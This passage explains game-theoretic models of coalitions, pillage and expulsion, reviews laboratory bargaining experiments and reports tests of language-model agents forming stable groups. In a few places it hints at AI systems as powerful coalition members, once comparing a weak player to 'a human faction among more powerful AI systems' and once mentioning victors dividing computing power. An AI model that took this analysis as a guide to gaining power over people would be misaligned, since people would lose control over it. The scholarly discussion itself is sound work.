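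All this assumes that the states can carry out the exchanges they agree on. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) later built a model with an explicit order of moves and nobody to enforce agreements. They concluded that in at least one abstract world, all states can keep their sovereignty under anarchy. This shows that such stability is possible, but not that it is likely.

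### Who ends with nothing?

In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, the losers are the states that no coalition needs, but in the pillage game where wealth is power, a player can lose everything even though others could have used its help. For example, when three players each hold a third of the wealth, all three are essential, but any two can rob the third and stop there.

A payment may not save the poorest player either. If the players start at (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and player 3 gives 0.1 to player 1, they reach (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), just as in the model of states. But player 2 is stronger than player 3 and can take player 3's remaining 0.15. Player 1 has no reason to interfere, because the result, (0.5, 0.5, 0), still leaves player 1 safe with half.

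Player 2, however, can become safe in both models by giving up some of its resources. If it gives 0.1 to player 1, the allocation becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is in the stable set of the pillage game.

The models differ because a pillage game lets a player rob a weaker one while everyone else stays neutral, whereas Niou and Ordeshook require a coalition with more than half of all resources. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) studies a game with that requirement. Each player's votes equal the player's wealth, and a majority can take everything. The core is the same as in the pillage game, but the stable set also includes every division in which one player has exactly half. The poorest player is therefore safe at (0.5, 0.35, 0.15) in that game.

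The pillage game and the model of states do share one result, that every player who still owns something in a stable division is essential. In every stable division of the wealth-is-power game, unless one player owns everything, the owners can form two groups with exactly half the wealth each. Each owner is essential because changing sides would give the other group a majority.

### Is pillage costless and certain?

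The assumption that pillage costs nothing is more reasonable than it sounds, because if both sides know who would win, the weaker side may hand over its property without a battle. Rowat and Kerber give the example of merchant ships that surrender to pirates instead of fighting.

When people do fight, the resulting losses can protect some divisions. As in the majority game, a division into equal thirds is safe if an attack would destroy at least 1/3 of the prize.

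But making attacks less rewarding can also weaken deterrence. Suppose that at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), player 3 is so well defended that no one would gain by attacking it, while player 2 has no defences. Player 3 no longer fears being next, so it has no reason to help player 2, who loses everything.

Distance could have a similar effect, because allies far apart cannot easily combine their forces. Jung adds regions to the wealth-is-power game and lets players join forces only within the same region. If players lack foresight, a division such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) can then belong to a stable set when the two poorer players are in different regions, because player 1 cannot rob both at once. Jung considers this result implausible, because player 1 could rob them one after the other. If players have foresight, adding regions does not change which divisions last.

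Pillage can also reduce the resources available if the new owner manages a farm or factory badly. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) finds that in games with production, the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient division. The most productive owner may be too weak to keep the property.

Whether the stronger side is certain to win matters even more than the cost of fighting. Suppose a coalition's chance of winning equals its share of the wealth on the two sides. If three players each hold a third of the wealth, two who attack the third have a 2/3 chance of winning everything and a 1/3 chance of losing everything. On average they get 2/3, which is what they already had. The same is true for every coalition and every division, so if the players care only about their average share, even a small cost of fighting makes every division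 safe.

The result changes if the odds are not proportional to wealth. Suppose two players have 0.6 and 0.4 of the total wealth. If their chances are proportional to the squares of their wealth, the richer one wins about 69 per cent of the time and has reason to attack if fighting costs less than 0.09. If their chances are proportional to the square roots, the poorer one wins about 45 per cent of the time and may want to attack instead. Jordan assumes the extreme case, in which the richer side always wins, however slight its advantage.

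## Which coalition lasts when its members can later be expelled?

Riker's argument doesn't cover what happens after the winners divide the prize. If they can then expel one another, a player who helps to exclude someone may be excluded next. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this danger in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008). One of their examples was the Soviet Politburo under Stalin, where men who had helped to purge their colleagues were often purged later.

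In the model, each player's power is fixed and known to everyone, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers. Unlike in a pillage game, players don't gain power by taking resources. Any group with more than half the total power can expel everyone else. Expelled players lose their share of the prize and have no say in what follows. The remaining players may then expel others, until no group strong enough to expel the rest wants to. Those left form the ruling coalition and divide the prize in proportion to their power.

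No promise binds in this model. A player who helps with an expulsion cannot get a guarantee of safety in return.

### Why three players can be safer than two

Two players cannot rule together for long unless they are equally powerful. If their powers are 4 and 5, the stronger player has more than half the total and expels the other.

Now suppose three players have powers 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third.

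| Pair | Whom they could expel | Who would go next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 4 |

If two players expelled the third, the weaker of the two would lose everything at the next step, so that player refuses to take part. All three therefore stay, with 25, 33 and 42 per cent of the prize. In the majority game, by contrast, the third player is always at risk because the other two can safely share the prize between themselves.

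The coalition needs its members to be fairly evenly matched. If their powers were 2, 4 and 7, the strongest player would have more than half the total and would rule alone.

### The recursive rule

Acemoglu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a rule for any number of players. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself self-enforcing. The definition refers to itself, but it is not circular, because each coalition's status depends only on that of smaller ones:

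1. Every single player is a self-enforcing coalition, since there is nobody left to expel.
2. For a larger coalition, list all the subgroups that have more than half its power.
3. If any subgroup on the list is self-enforcing, the larger coalition is not. If none is, the larger coalition is self-enforcing.
4. Among the self-enforcing coalitions that have more than half of everyone's power, the ruling coalition is the one with the least total power.

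The last step follows from proportional sharing, which makes every member prefer a weaker coalition, as under Gamson's rule. If someone proposes a self-enforcing coalition other than the weakest one, the members of the weakest one would all vote against it, because it would either exclude them or give them less. Together they have enough power to defeat it.

Acemoglu and colleagues also described a game in which players take turns proposing who should remain, and the others cast votes weighted by their power. Far-sighted players end up with the same ruling coalition, which is unique as long as no two coalitions are equally powerful.

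#### Four players

If a player with power 10 joins the three who have 3, 4 and 5, the total is 22, so the newcomer needs help to win. But anyone who helps will be expelled next, because even the players with 4 and 5 together are weaker than the newcomer. The three original players have a combined power of 12, which is enough to expel the newcomer, and they can trust one another afterwards, so the strongest player gets nothing.

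With powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest player gets nothing instead. The three weaker players have 13 out of 23 and could expel the strongest. But the player with 7 would then be stronger than the other two combined and would expel them, so those two refuse. The players with 4, 7 and 10 can rule together without the weakest player because 4 and 7 add up to 11, just enough to hold off the player with 10.

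### Coalitions of 1, 3, 7 or 15

When the players' powers are nearly but not exactly equal, a larger group always beats a smaller one. Only certain sizes are then self-enforcing.

| Members | Self-enforcing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | There is nobody to expel |
| 2 | No | The stronger member expels the other |
| 3 | Yes | Only a pair could expel the third member, and no pair lasts |
| 4 | No | Three can expel one |
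| 5 | No | Three can expel two |
| 6 | No | The stronger three of some split can expel the other three |
| 7 | Yes | It would take four, five or six members to expel the rest, and no coalition of those sizes lasts |

The next self-enforcing sizes are 15 and 31. Each is one more than twice the size before it, because a self-enforcing coalition can expel at most as many players as it has members. For example, a coalition of seven can expel seven others but not eight, so a group of 15 lasts.

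These coalitions are often much larger than the size principle predicts.

| Players | Bare majority | Ruling coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 15 | 8 | 15 |
| 101 | 51 | 63 |

With nine players, the two strongest are the ones who go, since the other seven form the weakest coalition of that size.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) reaches a partly similar result for a society that could use its voting rule to replace that rule. In one version of its model, the rules that would stay in force include dictatorship, majority voting among three people, and rules that give one person a veto but require that person to find partners. The results match only for sizes 1 and 3, and the model concerns changes to a constitution rather than the division of a prize.

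#### Why one arrival or departure matters

A self-enforcing coalition generally stops being self-enforcing when it gains or loses one member. If a newcomer is weaker than the existing members combined, they can expel the newcomer and carry on as before. If the newcomer is stronger, the newcomer can expel all of them.

The same reasoning covers departures. If the remaining members would be self-enforcing after one member left, then either they or that member alone could have expelled the other side from the beginning, so the original coalition would not have been self-enforcing.

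When one player dies or joins, others can lose their places. If one of seven nearly equal rulers dies, three of the remaining six are soon expelled. When a player with power 2 joins players with powers 3, 4 and 5, the weakest self-enforcing coalition becomes 2, 3 and 4, which excludes the previously safe player with power 5.

A stable coalition usually survives small changes in the players' powers. The coalition of players with powers 3, 4 and 5 would survive if the strongest member's power rose to 6, but not if it rose to 8.

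A rule meant to protect members can make one of them less safe. Suppose an expulsion requires more than 58 per cent of the power instead of more than half. The players with 3 and 4 have 58.3 per cent of the total, so they can still expel the player with 5. But the player with 4 would then have only 57.1 per cent of the remaining power, too little to expel the player with 3. The two weaker players can now trust each other, so their distrust no longer protects the strongest player.

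### What if the losers keep their vote?

In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), a short paper on military governments, Acemoglu and colleagues considered three players with powers 3, 4 and 5. All three stay in the ruling coalition if players outside it lose their vote on later decisions, but if outsiders can still vote, the players with powers 3 and 4 form a minimum winning coalition and leave out the player with 5.

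The coalition of the players with 4 and 3 lasts because the outsider can still vote. The player with 4 would like to expel the player with 3, but has only 4 of the total power of 12 and would need the outsider's help. A new coalition with the outsider would have a power of 9, so the player with 4 would get 44 per cent of the prize instead of 57.

The same comparison gives different results for the two groups of four.

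| Powers | Ruling coalition if outsiders lose their vote | Ruling coalition if outsiders keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 2, 10 |

In the last row, the player with 2 is useless if outsiders lose their vote. If outsiders keep it, that player is the best available partner for the player with 10, who needs only a little more power to win but needs it permanently, because the players with 4 and 7 can still vote against the coalition.

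In a game about seizing resources, a vote represents the ability to fight. A defeated player who keeps an army or a secure base can still help one winner against another. Complete victory disarms the losers and removes that help, which makes the winners less safe from one another, so they may need a larger coalition.

#### Impatient players

The 2009 paper also found that impatient players end up with a single ruler. They accept a larger share now even though they will lose everything later.

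Take the coalition of 3, 4 and 5 again, and suppose that a new prize of 1 arrives in each period and that only one expulsion can take place per period. The player with 3 receives 1/4 for as long as the coalition lasts. By helping the player with 4 to expel the player with 5, he or she would get 3/7 for one period and nothing after that. Weighting the present by 1 − δ and the future by δ, the player with 3 should agree if

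(1 − δ) × 3/7 > 1/4

which is true when δ is less than 5/12. The player with 4 then rules alone from the second period onward.

Any expulsion raises the shares of those who remain, at least for a while. If the players care almost entirely about the present, no coalition of two or more unequal players is safe.

Fear of a rival can have much the same effect as impatience. If the player with 3 thinks the coalition will probably break up soon anyway, the promise of 1/4 in every future period is worth less to that player.

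#### When it pays to be weaker

The 2009 paper also shows that a player may gain by being weaker. The table shows how a fourth player fares alongside players with powers 3, 4 and 5 when outsiders lose their vote.

| Power of the fourth player | Ruling coalition | Fourth player's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 22% |
| 4.5 | 3, 4, 4.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| 13 | 13 alone | 100% |

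A fourth player with a power of 10 would do better to give up more than half of it, if the others could see this and knew the loss was permanent. But the others would have trouble believing it, because the player would be tempted to keep the extra power secretly. The player with 0.5, by contrast, is too weak to keep the stronger members in check, as a human faction among more powerful AI systems might be.

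### When the losers form coalitions of their own

Expulsion removes the losers from the model for good. *Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) instead studies a society in which the losers remain and can organise against the winners. Power is given from the start, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, but each player wants to rank as high as possible in society rather than win a share of a prize.

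The players form coalitions. Every member of a stronger coalition ranks above every member of a weaker one, and stronger individuals rank higher within each coalition. In the main example, seven players are numbered from strongest to weakest, but their powers are so close that a larger group always beats a smaller one. They divide into the coalitions {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6} and {4}.

Players 3, 5 and 7 could each move up one place by dropping player 1. The table shows this move and two possible replies.

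| Event | Coalitions | Ranking from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {4} | 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 4 |
| Players 3, 5 and 7 drop player 1 | {3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {1}, {4} | 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 1, 4 |
| The other four unite | {1, 2, 4, 6}, {3, 5, 7} | 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 7 |
| Player 6 changes sides | {3, 5, 6, 7}, {1, 2, 4} | 3, 5, 6, 7, 1, 2, 4 |

Piccione and Razin count the original arrangement as stable because players 3, 5 and 7 won't drop player 1 for fear of the reply in the third row, which leaves them at the bottom.

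Their definition does not allow the last row, although all four members of the new coalition would gain. A reply may not include anyone from the coalition it is directed against, and player 6 belongs to that coalition. Without this restriction, the revolt might succeed, since players 3 and 5 end up higher than they started and player 7 no lower. Piccione and Razin defend the restriction as natural when the reply is a form of retaliation. It seems less natural when anyone can make an offer to anyone else, as in the majority game. If the definition did not allow for retaliation at all, no arrangement of seven or more nearly equal players would be stable, and the core would be empty.

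The odd-numbered players belong together whatever the players' exact powers. Player 1 has to be in the strongest coalition. If player 2 joined it, player 2 would rank second there but could rank first by uniting everyone else against player 1. Player 3 would rank second in either group, so has no reason to join the challengers. Each odd-numbered player is stronger than the next even-numbered player, so the odd-numbered players are stronger than all the others combined.

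With seven nearly equal players, the model of Acemoglu and colleagues keeps all of them in one ruling coalition, while this model puts only four at the top. In their model, losing any one player endangers the rest. In this one, the effect depends on who leaves. The others are unaffected if player 7 leaves, but if player 1 does, the strongest coalition becomes {2, 4, 6}, and players 3, 5 and 7, who had all belonged to the ruling group, end up in two lower coalitions.

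### How much depends on the assumptions?

#### Known and additive power

Under the recursive rule, a small difference in power can determine whether a coalition is self-enforcing. With powers 4, 7 and 10, the two weaker players together have only 1 more than the strongest. If they overestimate their own power, or if the strongest has hidden reserves, they may discover too late that the three-player coalition was never self-enforcing.

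Allies may also be weaker together than the sum of their individual powers. If poor coordination reduces any group's strength by a fifth, players with powers 4 and 7 have a combined strength of 8.8 and cannot resist a player with 10. The coalition of 3, 4 and 5 still lasts, because its two weaker members have a combined strength of 5.6, which is more than the strongest member's 5.

Like a pillage game, the model does not allow for fights with uncertain outcomes. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026), a survey of research on authoritarian rule, cites Newson and Trebbi's argument that many authoritarian regimes are balances between factions that cannot defeat each other. Groups that could expel someone in the model might prefer not to risk a fight.

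The survey also cites Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. This supports the idea that rulers have much to fear from people close to them, but it fits less well with the prediction that a ruling coalition stays unchanged once formed. In the model, later coups could come only from changes in power, impatience or mistakes, and far-sighted players with perfect information make no mistakes. Jandoc and Juarez (2019) tested a related model with human players in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*.

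#### Power that grows with resources

Fixed power is a strong assumption when the prize consists of weapons or factories, because capturing them makes a player stronger. Whether a coalition lasts then depends on how its members divide the spoils as well as on whom they expel. Suppose the players with 3, 4 and 5 expel the player with 10 and take over all of that player's power. If they divide it in proportion to their existing power, their relative strength stays the same and the coalition is still safe. If the player with 5 keeps 7 of the 10, that player has 12 of the total 22 and can expel the others.

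Jandoc and Juarez (2017) study games in which winners gain power from their shares and losers may take part in later rounds of coalition-building. The dissertation *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* finds that self-enforcement may fail when power changes in this way. Further limits on the players' powers or on the coalitions they can form are then needed to guarantee a coalition that lasts and that its members prefer to the alternatives.

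#### A fixed way of sharing

The recursive rule determines who remains in the coalition for a given method of sharing. Everyone prefers the coalition with the least total power if shares are proportional to power, and the one with the fewest members if shares are equal. If the players share part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to power, they may disagree. Weak members get most of their share from the equal part, so they care more about how many partners they have, while strong members care more about their partners' total power.

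Bargaining over shares causes a more serious problem. When outsiders keep their vote, the players with 3 and 4 form a stable pair only because the player with 5 cannot offer either of them better terms. If that player can make such offers, the three are playing the majority game again, and its core is empty.

When outsiders lose their vote, an offer of better terms is not enough to break up the coalition. The player with 5 can offer the player with 4 nearly the whole prize to help expel the player with 3, but can take it back once that player is gone. The player with 4 therefore has reason to refuse, and the coalition's membership is stable even if the players can make any offer they like. The division of the prize may not be stable, because if two of the three can vote to change the shares without expelling anyone, any division can again be overturned.

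#### No binding promises

If players could commit to never expelling a partner, even unequal pairs could last. The players with powers 3 and 4 could then leave out the player with 5, just as they do when outsiders keep their vote. With powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the strongest player could offer the weakest a permanent place, and together they would hold 12 of the total power of 23.

Without such a guarantee, fear of punishment can sometimes sustain an agreement, but permanent expulsion makes this difficult because the expelled member can no longer retaliate. A coalition of two has no third member to retaliate instead. In a larger coalition, the remaining members might punish the betrayer, but only if they are strong enough and do not gain from the betrayal themselves.

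## What happens when people and AI systems play these games?

When people in laboratory experiments divide a prize by majority vote, they usually leave someone out, as the size principle predicts. But the winners share more evenly than most models predict, and groups that divide a new prize each period often give everyone an equal share. Parliamentary cabinets follow the size principle less consistently. Researchers have tested language models mainly on other kinds of games.

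### An early experiment on coalitions

In 1954, Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering published one of the first experiments on games with more than two players. Roth (1993) explains in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that they hid the players' identities from one another and allowed only a few kinds of bids and replies, because no theory could yet deal with unrestricted negotiation. The players took home money in proportion to what they won.

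The results gave mixed support to the theories being tested. Players in symmetric positions often agreed on equal shares. The experimenters recommended that later studies put players in unequal positions, so that no division would be obviously fair. They also advised against keeping the same people together from game to game, because players tend to treat a series of games as one long game.

Players may split a prize equally for reasons other than fairness. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1957 that people often choose an outcome because it stands out and so helps them coordinate. In the three-player majority game, fairness to everyone would give each player a third. Two players who split the prize in half and leave the third player with nothing may have picked the division that was easiest to agree on.

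### Dividing a prize once

Most later experiments use the Baron–Ferejohn model, in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division that becomes final if a majority votes for it. In a typical session, three people divide $30. Each writes a proposal, and one is drawn at random for a vote. They play ten games, cannot recognise one another from game to game, and are paid for one game chosen at random.

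Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, collected the data from all such experiments published through 2018 and analysed those in which the players had equal bargaining power. They counted players as coalition members if they received at least 5 per cent of the prize. By that measure, 62 per cent of proposals were for minimum winning coalitions, and this proportion grew as players gained experience. But proposals that gave everyone a share were also common, and voters rarely rejected them. Groups accepted 85 per cent of proposals in the first round.

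The shares differed much more from the theory. The table gives the proposer's average share in first-round proposals once players had some experience. δ is the value of a share received one round later, as a fraction of its value now.

| Players | δ | Could players talk first? | Proposer's share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | No | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.67 |
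| 5 | 0.8 | No | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1 | No | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.5 | No | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The averages include proposals that gave everyone a share. Some proposers in groups of three kept only about a third, so those who formed a pair must have kept somewhat more than 0.52 on average. The figure for seven players comes from one study with few participants.

The theory predicts that proposers will take more when δ is lower, meaning that delay shrinks payoffs more. If δ is 0.5, a partner in a group of three can expect only 1/6 from another round and should accept any offer above that. In practice, proposers kept about half regardless of δ, but voters rejected more proposals when δ was higher.

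Baranski and Morton concluded that the equilibrium was a poor predictor of the proposer's share. In the published version, *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (2021), they described the outcomes as qualitatively in line with the equilibrium, because minimum winning coalitions were the most common, proposers got more than their partners, and most groups agreed immediately. The equilibrium thus predicts how many players will win better than it predicts what each will get.

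These experiments cannot show whether the losers would have overturned the agreement, because an accepted proposal ends the game.

#### Why proposers take less than predicted

Proposers may have reason to fear having their proposal rejected. In the standard equilibrium, players ignore the past, but Baranski and Morton found that real players punish failed proposers. In groups of three, the other two offered the failed proposer an average of 17 per cent of the prize in the next round, and offered each other 32 per cent. When each player's chance of proposing is included, a failed proposer could expect 28 per cent of the prize and each of the others 36 per cent.

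These figures can explain some of the proposers' restraint. A partner who expects 0.36 from another round should accept slightly more than that, which would leave the proposer with almost 0.64. But if the proposer can keep 0.5 for certain by offering an even split, asking for 0.64 and risking a fall to 0.28 is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 61 per cent. Baranski and Morton report that voters mostly rejected the few offers close to the theoretical minimum, so an even split may have been the better choice.

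In groups of five, a proposal can fail even though one of the partners voted for it. In the next round, players who had voted against it offered the failed proposer 11 per cent and other players 17 per cent. Players who had voted for it did not punish the proposer. There was weaker evidence that players also punished supporters of a failed proposal, giving them about 3 percentage points less than they gave its opponents.

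Players who rejected an offer benefited more often in smaller groups. In three-player groups, 69 per cent of those who voted against a first proposal that included them did better in the second round, compared with 33 per cent in five-player groups. A player who holds out for more is easier to replace in a larger group.

A dislike of inequality can make shares less even. The economist Maria Montero showed in 2007 that voters who dislike having less than others are more afraid of being left out next time, so they should accept lower offers, which lets the proposer take even more. Aversion to risk has a similar effect in this model. A dislike of inequality could still explain the even splits between partners if players think only about the current round.

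Another explanation is that players misjudge their chances of proposing. Salvatore Nunnari and Jan Zapal suggested in 2016 that players who have just missed a turn to propose expect to be chosen next, much as gamblers expect a win after a losing streak. Such players would demand a larger share to give up that chance. Baranski and Morton calculated that this error alone would justify an even split only if the proposer believed that the chance of being chosen again was close to zero.

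#### Private talks and counteroffers

When a majority is enough to approve a division, talking before the vote makes the division less equal. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020) describes a study by Agranov and Chloe Tergiman in which five players could send messages to any members of the group. Most messages were private. Players who were not proposing competed for a place in the coalition by naming the smallest share they would accept, and the proposer chose those who asked for the least. Nearly all groups agreed at once, and the vast majority of accepted divisions left two players out.

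When all five had to agree, however, groups that could talk divided the prize more equally than groups that could not. Most of their messages went to the whole group and were about fairness. No player could undercut a rival by accepting a smaller share, because the proposer needed everyone's vote.

Players divided the prize more equally when they could propose amendments. In 2003, Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer had groups of five divide $25 with and without amendments. Without them, groups agreed quickly, and three-member coalitions were the most common. With amendments, groups took considerably longer to agree, and coalitions with more than three members were frequent. Proposers still got more than anyone else, but less than they did without amendments.

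#### Prizes that the players produced themselves

People divide a prize differently if they helped to produce it. In a 2016 experiment by Baranski, five players first chose how much of their own money to put into a common fund, which the experimenter then doubled. The players then divided the fund under the Baron–Ferejohn protocol. In theory, past contributions should not affect the vote, so nobody should contribute.

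Players received shares in proportion to what they had contributed, and many coalitions included everyone. Contributions rose as the players gained experience. Victors did not produce the resources they captured, but some may have contributed much more than others to the victory. If they regarded those contributions as a claim on the prize, they might share it with partners whose votes they no longer needed.

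### Votes and ministries

Gamson's rule predicts that partners will share a prize in proportion to the votes they bring. Fréchette, Kagel and Massimo Morelli tested it in groups of three players with unequal votes, where any two could form a winning coalition. If the votes were 49, 49 and 2, for example, the rule would give the smallest player only 4 per cent of the prize in a coalition with one of the others. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, all three players get the same share on average if they are equally likely to propose.

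According to Agranov, the Baron–Ferejohn model fitted the results better than Gamson's rule, though not perfectly. Votes still had some effect. Baranski and Morton found that players with more votes asked for larger shares when they proposed and were harder to satisfy when others proposed, even though the extra votes gave them no advantage. They estimated that the effect on proposals would disappear after about 21 games.

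Morelli's alternative model, in which players name their demands in turn, predicts that partners with equal votes will share equally. In groups of five, most coalitions were minimum winning under both procedures. The first player to move got more than the others under both, but the advantage was smaller in the demand game. When one player had three times as many votes as each of the others, the two procedures' outcomes again differed less than the theories predict.

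Gamson's rule fits parliamentary cabinets better. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin found in 1973 that a party's share of the ministries rises almost one for one with its share of the coalition's seats. Small parties get slightly more than their proportional share, and the party that leads the negotiations does not get the large bonus that the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts.

Unlike strangers in a laboratory, parties that form a cabinet may have to work together for years, and each has to satisfy its own members of parliament. It is also hard to tell how the parties bargained just from how they divided the ministries, since even in the laboratory two quite different procedures led to similar divisions.

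Cabinets fit the size principle less well. In *Multiparty Government* (1990), Michael Laver and Norman Schofield examined western European governments from 1945 to 1987. When no party had a majority, about two-fifths of cabinets were minimal winning coalitions, about a quarter had surplus members, and more than a third were minority cabinets, which held less than half the seats.

A minority cabinet would be impossible if parties cared only about dividing ministries, because the parties outside it would have a majority and could take every ministry for themselves. Such a cabinet can survive because the outside parties may get laws they want without joining, or may disagree with one another too much to replace it. Cabinets are therefore only a loose test of theories about dividing a fixed prize. Victors who divide land or computing power may have fewer reasons to tolerate a coalition that is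 too weak to win.

### Dividing a new prize in every period

An experiment can show whether people overturn earlier agreements only if it lets them vote again. *The dynamics of distributive politics* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2011) reports the first laboratory experiment in which the last division stands until a majority replaces it. Three players divided a prize of 60 in each period, and a random draw after each period determined whether the game continued.

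In two versions of the game, the players could choose only among four divisions.

| Version | Equal division | Unequal divisions |
|---|---|---|
| A majority prefers any unequal division | (20, 20, 20) | (30, 30, 0), (30, 0, 30), (0, 30, 30) |
| A majority prefers the equal division | (20, 20, 20) | (30, 15, 15), (15, 30, 15), (15, 15, 30) |

The theory predicts that players in the first version will abandon equal shares and never return to them. Two of the three will always share the prize, but not always the same two. Suppose players 1 and 2 have 30 each. In every period there is a 1/3 chance that one of them will be replaced:

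1. Player 3 proposes with probability 1/3 and offers 30 to player 1 or player 2. That player already has 30, is indifferent, and accepts half the time. This contributes 1/6.
2. Player 1 or player 2 proposes with probability 2/3. Either would get 30 with any partner, so the proposer names player 3 half the time. The proposer is also indifferent when voting, and the change passes half the time. This contributes another 1/6.

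A pair should therefore last three periods on average. In the second version, short-sighted voters would never leave the equal division once they reached it, because any change would make two players worse off.

Battaglini and Palfrey found that behaviour differed between the two versions in the direction the theory predicts, with some exceptions. Existing divisions also tended to persist. According to Agranov, the version in which the equal division always loses came closest to the theory of those Battaglini and Palfrey tested.

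In another version, players could divide the 60 almost any way they liked. Kalandrakis found an equilibrium of this game in which each new proposer eventually takes everything. People rarely took everything, and often divided the prize equally among all three players.

Battaglini and Palfrey found little or no sign that fairness motivated the equal divisions. Players voted overwhelmingly for whichever division gave them more in the current period, and they took advantage of others when the standing division allowed it. Battaglini and Palfrey explained the equal divisions by assuming that additional money is worth less to players the more they already have. If the value of an amount is its square root, for example, a steady 20 is worth about 4.5 per period, while a one-in-three chance of 60 is worth about 2.6.

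The explanation fits the data, but it comes from a model fitted to the players' choices in the same game. It also requires extra money to become noticeably less valuable to players over the small sums involved. Players might prefer predictable earnings for another reason, such as avoiding the effort of bargaining over every new prize.

#### How often two players left out the third

Later experiments changed who could talk and who could propose. The first three rows of the table come from an experiment by David Baron, Renee Bowen and Nunnari, who let the members of a three-player group communicate in different ways. The last two rows come from an experiment by Agranov, Christopher Cotton and Tergiman in which there is no standing division. Agranov describes both experiments.

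| Rule | Minimum winning coalitions | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| The last division stands, no messages | Less than a third of outcomes | Most outcomes include everyone |
| The last division stands, private messages | Nearly half | Fewer outcomes include everyone |
| The last division stands, public messages | Almost none | More outcomes include everyone |
| The proposer stays in power while a majority agrees | Slightly more than half | The others include everyone |
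| A random draw selects a new proposer each time | A minority | Most groups share equally |

Private talks again helped players exclude someone. When players could talk, whether privately or publicly, lasting coalitions formed more often and survived longer. This fits the idea that an understanding between partners can keep either from accepting a better offer from outside.

In theory, if players ignore the past, letting a majority keep a proposer in power should make no difference. In the experiment, when a majority could do this, the same proposers stayed in power for long stretches and gave steady shares to the same partners. These proposers earned much more than other players over the whole game. When a random draw replaced the proposer each time, nobody could build a lasting group of partners, and most groups shared equally.

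Agranov infers from this that players used punishment and rewarded loyalty. Battaglini and Palfrey describe voters who looked only at their immediate payoff, but the two accounts concern different games. A player has more to gain from loyalty when a majority can keep the same proposer in power.

A player with a veto can gradually gain control of the standing division. In an experiment that Nunnari published in 2019, most outcomes gave something to the veto player and to at most one of the other two. The veto player's share grew over time, and once a group reached a division that gave the veto player most of the prize, that division lasted. These results agree with the theory, but because the change was gradual, the other players earned some income in the meantime. More patient groups were more likely to keep divisions that gave both non-veto players substantial shares.

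None of these experiments produced the endless replacement of one division by another that McKelvey's theorem seemed to suggest. However, their rules gave some protection to existing agreements, since only one player could propose a division at a time. In an actual conflict, several players could make offers at once, and an excluded player would not have to wait for a random draw to make one.

### Do people foresee that they may be expelled next?

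Under the recursive rule, players with powers 3, 4 and 5 stay together only if the weaker two look ahead. If the player with 3 thinks only about the next division, he or she will help expel the player with 5 and then be expelled too.

*An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, a chapter of Jandoc's dissertation *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, reports an experiment on a simplified game of this kind. Jandoc and Juarez later used the same title for a 2019 paper. In the chapter's experiment, many participants at first played short-sighted strategies. Others tended to choose the coalition that paid them most, especially when they knew that a large proportion of their opponents were short-sighted. With experience, players became more strategic and behaved more as the model predicts.

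The need for experience makes the model harder to apply to permanent expulsion. Laboratory players can learn from a mistake and play again, but a member of a real ruling coalition who helps expel the wrong partner may not get another chance. Coalition members might instead learn from what happened to others, as politburo members could from earlier purges, or work out the consequences in advance.

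A short-sighted player also endangers the others. In the example, the player with 5 loses everything because the player with 3 fails to look ahead, and understanding the game perfectly doesn't prevent this. The coalition is safe only if its members can be fairly confident of one another's foresight. A member who expects someone else to make a mistake may have reason to act first.

### Tests on language models

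Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether language models form stable groups in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*. They ran 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which were several generations old by then. Each agent had a profile of skills, such as mathematics and logic, and stated which group it preferred to be in.

The test was whether the resulting groups were Nash-stable, meaning that no single agent would rather work alone or move to another group, even one that doesn't want it. The results depended strongly on the instructions the models received.

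| Method | Episodes with a stable result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 41.8% |
| Greedy matching, a simple rule that looks only one step ahead | 52.1% |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 58.4% |
| Instructions to compare coalitions in five steps | 73.2% |

A group's value in this game comes from its members' skills, not from resources seized from others. Guo and colleagues take the highest level of each skill among the members, average these levels, and subtract a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a group of k agents. The members then share the value equally.

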